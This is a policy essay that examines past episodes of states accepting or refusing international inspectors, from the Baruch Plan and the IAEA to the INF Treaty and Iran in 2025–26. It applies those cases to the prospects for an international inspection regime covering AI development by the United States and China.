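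The United Nations' *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet delegation had stopped discussing the Commission's draft report by the end of the year. The report followed the American plan, and the Commission approved it on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, dates the vote to 31 December, perhaps because the Commission sent the report to the Security Council that day. An abstention was enough to stop the plan, since the Soviet Union could veto it in the Council. According to OSTI, the official Soviet reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

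### Inspect first or disarm first?

Each government proposed the sequence of steps that would leave it safer if the agreement broke down halfway. Under the American sequence, inspectors might survey Soviet mines and plants in the first year, and the United States might destroy its bombs in the fifth. If the two governments fell out in the third year, Washington would still have every bomb and would also know where the Soviet programme was. Under Gromyko's sequence, the same quarrel would leave the United States without bombs, while the Soviet Union might have revealed almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call the American sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process, having given up little itself.

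Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made Moscow's case. He said the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: what Americans didn't know about its scientific progress, and what they didn't know about its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, the factories to make more, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace complained that Baruch was asking Moscow to show both cards immediately, and that Washington would then decide whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the plan let the Americans go on making bombs through most of the process.

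The Soviet Union had good reason to keep both secrets. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and could not quickly learn to exploit poor ore. An accurate survey might have shown him that he was wrong, and it would also have shown where to attack. In the years before the first Soviet test, several American generals and newspaper columnists argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. A Soviet official who read the American press had reason to object to revealing these locations, even without a theory of capitalist domination.

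The United States also had secrets, including the size of its arsenal, which was fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and its attempt to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. But the sequence of steps in the Baruch Plan let it withhold most of its military information until the Authority existed and keep its bombs until the control system worked.

The Soviet Union also could not take back what it disclosed, such as the location of a mine, whereas the United States could destroy its bombs and still have engineers who knew how to build more. Baruch estimated that a country might make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a working plant, compared with several years if it started from nothing. Making concessions first was therefore more dangerous for Moscow than it may have looked to Washington.

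Gromyko's alternative was no fairer. The American army was demobilising quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and according to OSTI, this is why Washington would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Building an international inspectorate would have taken far longer than the three months allowed for disarmament. In the meantime, a disarmed United States would have had no reliable way to tell whether a secret Soviet programme was about to produce the only bombs in the world.

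Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council did. The Soviet Union defended the veto because it expected the new Authority to side with the United States. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American. His forecast was reasonable, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN at the time.

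### Would Stalin have accepted better terms?

Stalin might have refused even a treaty that treated both sides equally. He had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and he expected either to catch up with the Americans or to offset their lead with conventional forces. He also opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was "certain" Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents.

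The main rival to the domination explanation is that Stalin wanted the atomic bomb on any terms and would have objected to any inspector. For 1946, I find nothing in the record that rules this out.

 

The two explanations overlap, however. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. A ruler who expects the only atomic power to dominate him has a reason to want a bomb. Better terms might have reduced that fear without changing Stalin's decision.

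Washington did not test Stalin with a generous offer either. The Acheson-Lilienthal report seems to have been written in the belief that its scheme could work, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch's motives are less clear. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he may have wanted to protect the United States in case the plan failed. The historian Shane Maddock considers the plan an obvious propaganda ploy. The Soviet side also wanted publicity, along with whatever it could learn about the American programme.

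Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. They admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so their account of Stalin is less certain than their account of Baruch. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

### What the Paris talks asked of Moscow

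On 5 June 1947 George Marshall, the American secretary of state, offered economic aid to Europe and suggested that the Europeans draw up a joint programme for using it. The British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, invited Molotov to Paris to discuss a reply, and the talks opened on 27 June.

Soviet officials were suspicious of the Marshall Plan from the beginning. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky 1994) contains two separate studies of their thinking, based on newly opened archives. On 9 June, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, reported that he could see the outlines of a Western European bloc directed against the Soviet Union. The economist Evgenii Varga told Molotov that the United States had to sell its surplus goods abroad on credit to soften a coming slump, and wanted the greatest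 possible political benefit in return.

Varga's analysis was hostile, but it also gave Moscow a reason to attend, because if the Americans needed to lend, they might not demand much in return. The Politburo accepted the invitation on 21 June, and the next day Molotov encouraged Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to seek a part in the programme. On 24 June Novikov described the plan as a more effective way of subordinating Europe to American capital, but still advised his government to attend. Molotov took more than 100 people with him.

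Molotov's instructions show that Moscow did not want to disclose its resources. He was to find out how much aid the Americans would offer and on what conditions. He could discuss each country's needs, but he was not to let the meeting evaluate and confirm the countries' resources or draft economic plans for them. The Soviet government wanted each state to write its own request and the ministers to send all the requests to Washington together.

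Bevin and Bidault wanted a committee to examine the requests and coordinate them. To decide whether a country needed imported coal, for example, the committee would have to know how much coal the country mined and which industries used it. The instructions gave sovereignty and economic independence as the grounds for objecting to this kind of scrutiny, and did not mention military secrets. Molotov also feared that a joint programme would keep Eastern Europe as a supplier of raw materials to Western factories and put German industry to work before Germany had paid reparations to the Soviet Union.

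Parrish and Narinsky disagree about how open Moscow was to a deal. Parrish takes the size of the delegation and Molotov's mild opening speech as signs that he came to negotiate. Narinsky thinks the ban on assessing resources ruled out an agreement in advance. Both can be partly right, since Molotov may have hoped the others would give way.

Early on 30 June, Molotov received a Soviet intelligence report about meetings in London between British ministers and Will Clayton, an American under secretary of state. According to the report, they had agreed to run European recovery through committees for coal, steel, transport and food, to treat Germany as the key to Europe's economy, and to oppose reparations from current German production. Narinsky judges the information accurate. Molotov took a harder line that day and told Stalin in a message that the United States wanted a European body through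 which it could interfere in other countries' affairs.

The talks ended within days. Narinsky dates the Soviet refusal to 2 July, while Parrish dates Molotov's closing speech to 3 July. In that speech, Molotov warned that the Anglo-French plan would split Europe into two groups.

### Czechoslovakia changes its answer

Bevin and Bidault then invited 22 governments to a second conference, due to open on 12 July. On 5 July Molotov asked the Soviet Union's allies to attend, speak against the plan and then leave, taking as many other delegations with them as they could. But on the night of 6 July he advised them to delay their replies, and the following night he told them to refuse.

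By then Czechoslovakia had publicly agreed to attend the conference. Its prime minister, Klement Gottwald, was a Communist, but he led a coalition and told a Soviet diplomat that the other parties would not support a reversal. On 9 July he and several colleagues flew to Moscow. Stalin saw Gottwald alone first and, by Gottwald's account, furiously demanded that the government cancel its decision. Stalin later told the whole delegation that the conference was part of a Western plan to isolate the Soviet Union, and that attending would let the West use them against it. The Czechoslovak cabinet unanimously withdrew its acceptance before the conference opened.

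These few days are the best evidence that Moscow feared losing Eastern Europe. Novikov had warned of a Western bloc a month earlier, but Molotov still went to Paris. In early July Moscow learned how eager the Czechoslovak and Polish governments were for American money, and how little it could rely on coalition governments to walk out when told to. That fear better explains why Stalin forbade his allies to attend than why Molotov had left the first talks, where the immediate disputes were over the joint programme and Germany.

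Stalin's fear was well founded. American officials had decided that Eastern European countries could take part only if they loosened their almost exclusive economic ties to the Soviet Union. Bevin told Clayton that Russia could not hold its satellites against the attraction of American help. He and Bidault each told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would refuse to cooperate. They had invited Molotov mainly because openly excluding the Soviets would have angered the left in France and Italy.

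This history gives some support to historians who blame American ambition for the Cold War. *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy* (Cox and Kennedy-Pipe, 2005) summarises the best-known version of that view, William Appleman Williams's argument that the conflict came from an American drive to open the whole world to free enterprise. Parrish and Narinsky offer less one-sided accounts. Parrish argues that both sides' policies were largely defensive but that each looked like an attack to the other. Narinsky calls the Soviet walkout a serious diplomatic blunder because it gave the Marshall Plan's organisers the result they wanted. Since the organisers hoped Moscow would refuse, its refusal is weak evidence of how it would have treated a sincere offer.

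### A rival's lead, its rules and its questions

The American lead was a much larger obstacle in 1946 than in 1947. Gromyko told the Atomic Energy Commission that the secret of atomic energy could not remain the property of one country or group of countries indefinitely, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report. No change in the Authority's voting rules would have met that objection while the United States kept its bombs. In 1947, American wealth drew Molotov to Paris. He objected to the rules attached to it, and he might have stayed in the talks if the plan had only passed on each country's request.

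Moscow resisted disclosure both times, but for different reasons. Uranium deposits and atomic plants were military secrets that an enemy could use in an attack, so the timing of disclosure mattered greatly. Coal and steel figures were less dangerous in themselves, but a committee that could check them could also tell a government how to run its economy. Moscow would have objected to that whatever order the steps came in. A better sequence might therefore have helped with the Baruch Plan, but it would not have helped with the Marshall Plan.

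China's reaction to the slowdown proposal of September 2026 resembles the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan more than the refusal of the Marshall Plan. Amodei wanted China to cooperate in a slowdown while the United States kept its chip controls, much as Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to accept inspection while the United States kept its bombs. The Soviet record suggests that a promise to remove the imbalance later will not satisfy a government that fears the other side will stop halfway.

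The comparison is limited, though, because only the United States had atomic weapons in 1946, whereas both the United States and China build advanced AI. Each has secrets to protect and systems to restrict, which could make it easier for them to exchange concessions of similar value at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe think a rough balance of power would have made a fair bargain easier to find in the 1940s.

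Other differences make international control harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A copy of a model's weights is easier to hide than a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI already has great economic value, so controls would disrupt far more than a few state-run plants. Additional nuclear weapons also add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after any attack, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI would stop adding to a country's power. The Soviet Union eventually let American inspectors live beside its missile factory at Votkinsk, but by then it had a vast arsenal of its own. A state that is behind in AI may never feel that it has caught up enough to accept inspectors.

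The Marshall Plan is an even weaker guide, because it came with money that war-damaged countries badly needed. No existing AI body offers a great power anything comparable, so a great power loses little by staying out. The leading power, the United States, has also changed its position. In 1946 it proposed an international authority with inspectors, though its officials soon stopped expecting one. It now rejects global control of AI altogether, so there is no American plan for China to refuse.

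## Why have wary states admitted inspectors, and why have some shut them out?

Wary states have mostly admitted inspectors when the terms kept their most dangerous secrets out of view, or when a rival had to open the same kinds of sites too. The Soviet Union and China joined the IAEA without opening any weapons plants. American inspectors first entered Soviet missile bases in 1988, when Soviet teams could also visit American ones. Governments have shut inspectors out when they feared what a visit would reveal, as the United States did over biological weapons in 2001 and as Iran has done at its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025.

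### Moscow joins an agency that would not inspect it

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency that would collect nuclear material from countries that had bombs and supply it to others for peaceful use. Fischer, in a history of the IAEA, describes the first Soviet reactions as dismissive. Moscow wanted every state to renounce nuclear weapons first, much as it had in 1946. Molotov also protested that the scheme would spread weapons-grade material around the world. The American diplomat Gerard Smith later recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how Washington would stop the spread, the Americans could reply only that "ways could be found".

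In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the International Atomic Energy Agency with or without Soviet help, and it began drafting a statute with its allies and some uranium producers. On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered the agency 50 kg of uranium-235 in a form too dilute for bombs.

Several things had changed since the Baruch Plan. Stalin had died in 1953, and Fischer thinks the agreement would have been inconceivable in his last years. The Soviet Union also had its own atomic weapons. The terms were much easier, too. Members only had to pay their share of the costs, and they had to accept inspectors only if they took the agency's help. The Soviet Union was already offering reactors to friendly states and did not need that help.

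Soviet negotiators then helped to design the agency. The statute gave lasting seats on the Board of Governors to the five countries most advanced in atomic technology, which everyone understood to include the Soviet Union. The Board would appoint inspectors and judge whether a state was complying. At Moscow's suggestion, the statute also required the agency to report to the Security Council when its work raised questions of international security. Fischer points out that this let the Soviet Union use its veto, which the Baruch Plan had tried to prevent.

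Three days after Moscow agreed to join these talks, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies," a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange maps of their military sites and photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as espionage. The plan was reciprocal and the Soviet Union had the bomb, but its bomber force was weaker than many Americans believed, and aerial photographs would have shown this. The Soviet Union rejected this plan for inspecting its own territory in the same week that it agreed to help build a body that would inspect other countries.

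### Moscow changes its mind about safeguards

Joining the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not lead the Soviet Union to support inspection. In 1958 the United States agreed that Euratom, Western Europe's atomic organisation, could apply its own safeguards to its members. According to Fischer, this removed Moscow's main incentive to help build the IAEA's safeguards system, because the agency could not check West Germany, the country the Soviet Union distrusted most.

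Soviet delegates sided instead with countries that saw safeguards as a form of domination. At the 1956 conference on the statute, several developing countries had likened safeguards to neo-colonialism. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha warned that "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the Board, could dominate any state that took the agency's help. By 1961 Soviet officials were calling safeguards a spider's web that capitalists had designed to throttle the nuclear progress of developing countries, a charge of domination as blunt as any Beijing has made about AI.

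In June 1963 the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend safeguards to large reactors. He told a startled Board that his government had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

Fischer considers three explanations. The French official Bertrand Goldschmidt credited the thaw between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union had also learned the danger of careless exports by helping China towards a bomb and then quarrelling with it. Fischer has no doubt that the underlying cause was West Germany's growing nuclear programme, although nobody could be certain in 1963 that the IAEA would ever inspect it.

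Soviet officials stopped calling IAEA safeguards a spider's web while Khrushchev was still in power. To change its position, his government only had to decide that it wanted inspectors in other countries' plants. It did not have to open its own or revise its opinion of capitalism. The change still had a large effect. The number of states with IAEA safeguards agreements rose from 11 in June 1964 to 32 six years later. When governments negotiated a wider system in 1970 and 1971, the two superpowers were among those pressing for strong rights of access, which neither would have to grant.

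### China joins the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons and had no duty to accept inspectors. China qualified for the second group because it had tested its first bomb in October 1964, but it still denounced the treaty as discriminatory and as a way for the two superpowers to keep their monopoly.

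Until 1971, the People's Republic of China could not join the IAEA because the government in Taiwan held the Chinese seat. Fischer describes how the United States gathered the votes, session after session, to keep Beijing out. In 1971 the Board followed the UN General Assembly and recognised the People's Republic, but China did not decide to join for another twelve years. It became a member in 1984.

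By then Deng Xiaoping was opening the economy and wanted foreign reactors. Foreign suppliers were more willing to sell to a member of the IAEA, and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1985. It also gained one of the seats on the agency's Board of Governors for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. China signed an agreement with the agency in 1988 that let it choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection.

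China joined the NPT in March 1992. France, the only other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, had announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one outside. Beijing was also trying to repair its foreign relations after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same two classes of state when China joined in 1992 as it had in 1968, and China had always belonged to the better-treated one. China's complaint that the treaty was discriminatory may have been sincere, particularly as it appealed to poorer countries that Beijing hoped to lead. But the inequality was still there when China dropped its refusal to join. China joined because what it wanted from other countries had changed.

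### American inspectors at Soviet missile bases

Soviet leaders had long resisted foreign inspectors at their military sites. During talks on a nuclear test ban, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, but the Americans wanted at least seven. In 1963 the two governments settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests and so did not need inspections.

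Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was much less attached to secrecy. In September 1986 the Soviet Union and 34 other states agreed in Stockholm that each would accept up to three inspections a year of military activity on its territory, with no right to refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under this agreement in August 1987.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December, went much further. The two sides promised to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty was their first arms control agreement with intrusive verification. They exchanged lists of their missile sites, and each sent teams to check the other's list.

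The first American team arrived at Rechitsa, an SS-20 missile base, on 1 July 1988. The Federation of American Scientists counts 114 American inspections in sixty days, covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The sites included 79 operating bases, 19 storage sites, 12 repair facilities and 3 factories. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections at 21 American sites. Other counts of the Soviet sites differ slightly. International Information Programs, a US government service, says Moscow declared 133.

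After these first checks, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year. Each could also watch the other destroy its missiles. The Soviet Union finished eliminating its 1,846 in May 1991, and the United States destroyed 846. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* says the Americans insisted on permanent monitoring at factory gates such as Votkinsk's. A mobile missile is easy to hide once it has left the factory, so the gate was the best place to look.

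In return, the United States had to accept Soviet inspectors at American companies. By early July 1988, seventy Soviet inspectors had taken up positions at six sites in four Western states, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. One of the sites was a General Dynamics plant in San Diego. Soviet monitors were also stationed permanently at a Hercules plant in Utah that made Pershing II missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Private ownership did not keep these inspectors out, which matters for AI because private companies own most of the data centres an inspectorate would want to visit.

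The United States had originally asked for even more access, including the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. For years, American officials could expect the Soviet Union to refuse. When Soviet negotiators accepted the idea in 1987, American intelligence agencies and weapons makers faced the prospect of Soviet inspections at their own facilities. The United States was unwilling to accept inspections that broad, so it narrowed its proposal, and the treaty limited visits to agreed sites.

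The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over how to measure underground nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty had limited tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Soviet scientists preferred seismology, which estimates the size of a blast from tremors far away. American officials preferred CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushes it.

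In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Each side saw the other's equipment at work and tried both methods on the same explosions. The governments agreed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after they signed it. The experiment let each government find out what inspection would involve while committing to only a single visit. Two rivals could do something similar in a data centre before agreeing on any rule for AI.

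### Which causes recur?

The table compares the conditions in which the Soviet Union and China accepted an inspecting body or its inspectors.

| Acceptance | Deterrent of its own | Seat on the governing board | Lighter duties | Access to technology | Reciprocity | New leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union joins the IAEA, 1955–57 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Soviet Union backs safeguards, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
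| China joins the IAEA, 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China joins the NPT, 1992 | Yes | Already had one | Yes | Some | No | Partly |
| Soviet Union admits American inspectors, 1986–88 | Yes | No board | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A nuclear deterrent is the only condition present in all of these cases. It probably helped, because a country that can retaliate has less to fear from an enemy who knows where its bases are. But it cannot explain why states agreed when they did. The Soviet Union had the bomb for 37 years before it agreed to the Stockholm inspections, and China had it for nearly 20 years before it joined the IAEA.

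A seat on the IAEA's Board let governments take part in its discussions but did not make them support inspection. Soviet officials were complaining about the "spider's web" of inspection four years after their country joined the Board. Access to technology mattered to China, which wanted to buy reactors, but not to the Soviet Union, which was giving them away to win friends.

Lighter duties best explain the first four acceptances. The nuclear powers accepted the IAEA and the NPT largely because both exempted them. That bargain would be of little use for AI. Exempting the nuclear powers made sense because the system was meant to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but the most advanced AI developers are in the United States and China. A body that exempted those two countries might attract both, but it would have very little left to inspect.

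This makes the INF Treaty the more useful precedent, since it gave both sides the same duties. Reciprocity alone would not have been enough, as Khrushchev showed when he rejected Open Skies. Gorbachev, unlike Khrushchev, wanted better relations and lower military spending. He also stood to gain the removal of American Pershing II missiles, which could have reached Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes.

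The exchange did not have to be equal in size either. The Soviet Union opened about six times as many sites to the first inspections as the United States did, and destroyed more than twice as many missiles. Gorbachev accepted the same rules for both sides even though they exposed more Soviet territory. Another leader with the same missiles might have refused, and a treaty that depends on one person's outlook is an unreliable model.

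Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, after the agreed thirteen years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and there were no longer inspectors to check the claim on the ground. The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it was leaving the treaty.

### The United States refuses inspection of biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. From 1995 member states negotiated a protocol that would have made governments declare their most sensitive laboratories, allow visits to them, and accept an investigation if another member suspected a violation.

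In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said it would not catch cheats and would endanger both American defences against germ weapons and drug companies' secrets. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

The two objections are compatible, because inspectors could miss a weapons programme and still steal trade secrets. They would mainly visit laboratories that governments had declared, so honest countries would risk exposing their secrets while a cheating country worked somewhere else. Weapons work is also hard to detect because the equipment for making a vaccine can also make a weapon, and a small laboratory is easy to clean before a visit.

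But the United States also had secret research it did not want inspectors to see. In September 2001, American reporters revealed that government scientists had secretly built a small germ production plant and a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed, and a rival government could have used the discovery to accuse the United States of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

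The United States had no superpower rival, and it refused inspection under the protocol simply because it expected to lose more secrets than it would learn. It did not describe the protocol as any country's bid for domination. Several other states, including China and Iran, also objected to the draft, but because the United States refused, they did not have to say whether they would have signed.

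The United States accepted chemical weapons inspectors in 1997, but a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. American chemical companies had helped shape the chemical weapons treaty and wanted it, whereas drug companies fought the biological weapons protocol. This suggests that an AI inspectorate would need the support of American AI companies as well as the White House.

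### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The Security Council imposed inspectors on Iraq in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, had the right to go anywhere in the country to find and destroy chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes, and it destroyed many weapons. Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start and denied having produced biological weapons until 1995, when it admitted that it had.

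Iraqi officials also said that the inspectors were spies, and they were partly right. UNSCOM borrowed its experts and much of its information from governments. In early 1999, American officials told reporters that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, at least some of the time without UNSCOM's knowledge. Inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed targets that included units protecting Saddam Hussein.

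The IAEA had seen this danger decades earlier. Fischer records that in 1961 its Board insisted that inspectors be full-time agency officials rather than national officials on temporary loan. A government could also reject an individual inspector, was entitled to a week's notice of a normal visit, and could have its own officials accompany the inspectors. When the UN replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it put the new inspectors on its own payroll. These rules lower the risk of spying but also give a cheating state more time and warning.

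Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002 under threat of war. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States invaded anyway in March 2003. Other governments could conclude that inspectors may serve an attacker's intelligence services, and that an inspection that finds no banned weapons may not prevent an attack.

### Iran closes its bombed sites

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970, so it has a legal duty to admit IAEA inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of that duty because it had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June.

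The IAEA gave its account of what followed in a report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. The agency stopped its work when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

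The two sides twice came close to a settlement. In September 2025 Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared sites. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, after Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

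Iran kept the bombed sites closed to inspectors. In September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* names Russia, China and Niger as the three opponents. The referral carried little threat because Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Their votes against it do show how either government may treat an inspectorate's findings about a friendly state.

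Iran says it is protecting itself. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, by the AP reporter Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026), reports that Iran told the IAEA in November that inspection talks could not proceed amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats by the President of the United States". Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. It still promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, said that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect.

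The agency replies that it cannot do its job. Before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025, so the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some. In the November report, it acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" and suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

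Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026. It runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%, so a visit reveals little that an attacker would want to know. Iran first told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and inspectors were due to arrive on the day the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Disclosing its location now would help the inspectors but, unlike a visit to Bushehr, might also help an attacker.

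At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran and the agency seem close on this point, since Grossi has told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. A condemnation would lose the agency some Western goodwill without preventing further strikes. The threat of those strikes is the larger obstacle to inspections, and the IAEA has no power to remove it.

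Fear of attack cannot fully explain Iran's refusal, however, because Iran was already failing to explain the uranium traces in 2019, six years before the strikes. The refusal also increases the danger Iran fears, since a hidden stock of uranium gives its enemies a reason to attack again. The Iranian case is probably the most alarming one for a state that sees its rival's AI programme as a bid for domination, because no international secretariat could promise that nobody would use the state's declarations to choose targets.

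### Less famous inspections

These cases are few, and they are well known because each was a crisis or a breakthrough. A full list of the times governments considered inspection, including the offers they turned down in private, might show quite different outcomes. In most of these cases, several conditions also changed together, so nobody can say which one was decisive. For example, Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet economy weakened and American missiles arrived in Europe within a few years of each other.

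Dependence on a supplier seems to have mattered more in the less dramatic parts of the IAEA's history. Japan asked for the agency's safeguards in 1958 and became the first country to receive them. In the 1960s the United States told countries that bought its nuclear technology to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. According to Fischer, all of them except Japan objected strenuously at first. They apparently preferred inspectors from a friendly country to strangers who might come from a hostile one, but they gave way because they needed American fuel.

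A similar exchange was under way in late 2026. Saudi Arabia had recently accepted IAEA inspection of its declared nuclear sites and was awaiting congressional approval of a deal for American nuclear technology, according to *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026). It had not signed the Additional Protocol, which would have let inspectors make surprise visits to undeclared sites. The United States could similarly offer AI chips to countries that accept inspection. Such an offer would be harder to make to China, because Washington restricts chip sales there to keep the country behind.

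## When does a state gain from letting a rival's inspectors in?

A state gains from admitting a rival's inspectors when the restraint they make possible is worth more to it than the secrets they may learn. This depends on how likely the rival is to cheat, how soon inspectors would notice, and how much harm the rival could do with whatever else its inspectors saw. A government that believes its rival wants domination expects more cheating and more harm, so it may refuse an inspection that a less suspicious government in the same position would accept.

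### Why states don't simply add more inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals spend heavily on an arms race to reach some balance of power when they could agree on the same balance and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete because it doesn't explain why governments so often refuse to give the other side enough access to prove that they aren't cheating.

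In one mathematical model, a state could arm in secret and its rival wants to stop it. In each round, the rival either proposes a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly action, such as an air strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to pay for a weapons programme that may fail. If it keeps inspectors out, the rival has to rely on national technical means. If it lets them in, the inspectors are more likely to spot the programme, but they may also find targets, recruit spies or learn how weak the army is.

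An agreement can work without any inspectors if cheating doesn't pay. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance λ that one round of secret work produces the weapon, times the gain G from having it, minus the cost k of the work. The left-hand side is what the cheating state stands to lose. S is the value that the two states save by avoiding a race or a war, which the worried state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheating state loses this reward if the weapon appears, or if the work fails and the other side detects the attempt, which it does with probability τ. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts these losses because they arrive a round later.

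Inspectors make cheating easier to detect, which raises τ. If they revealed only whether the state was arming, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than it would have gained without a deal, because its rival would see the new programme at once and respond as it would have anyway. Until then, both sides would save the cost of the race.

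The difficulty starts when inspectors learn anything else of military use. Access must then reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or to build up its own forces. For some weapons, no level of access does both, so the two states race even though both would prefer not to.

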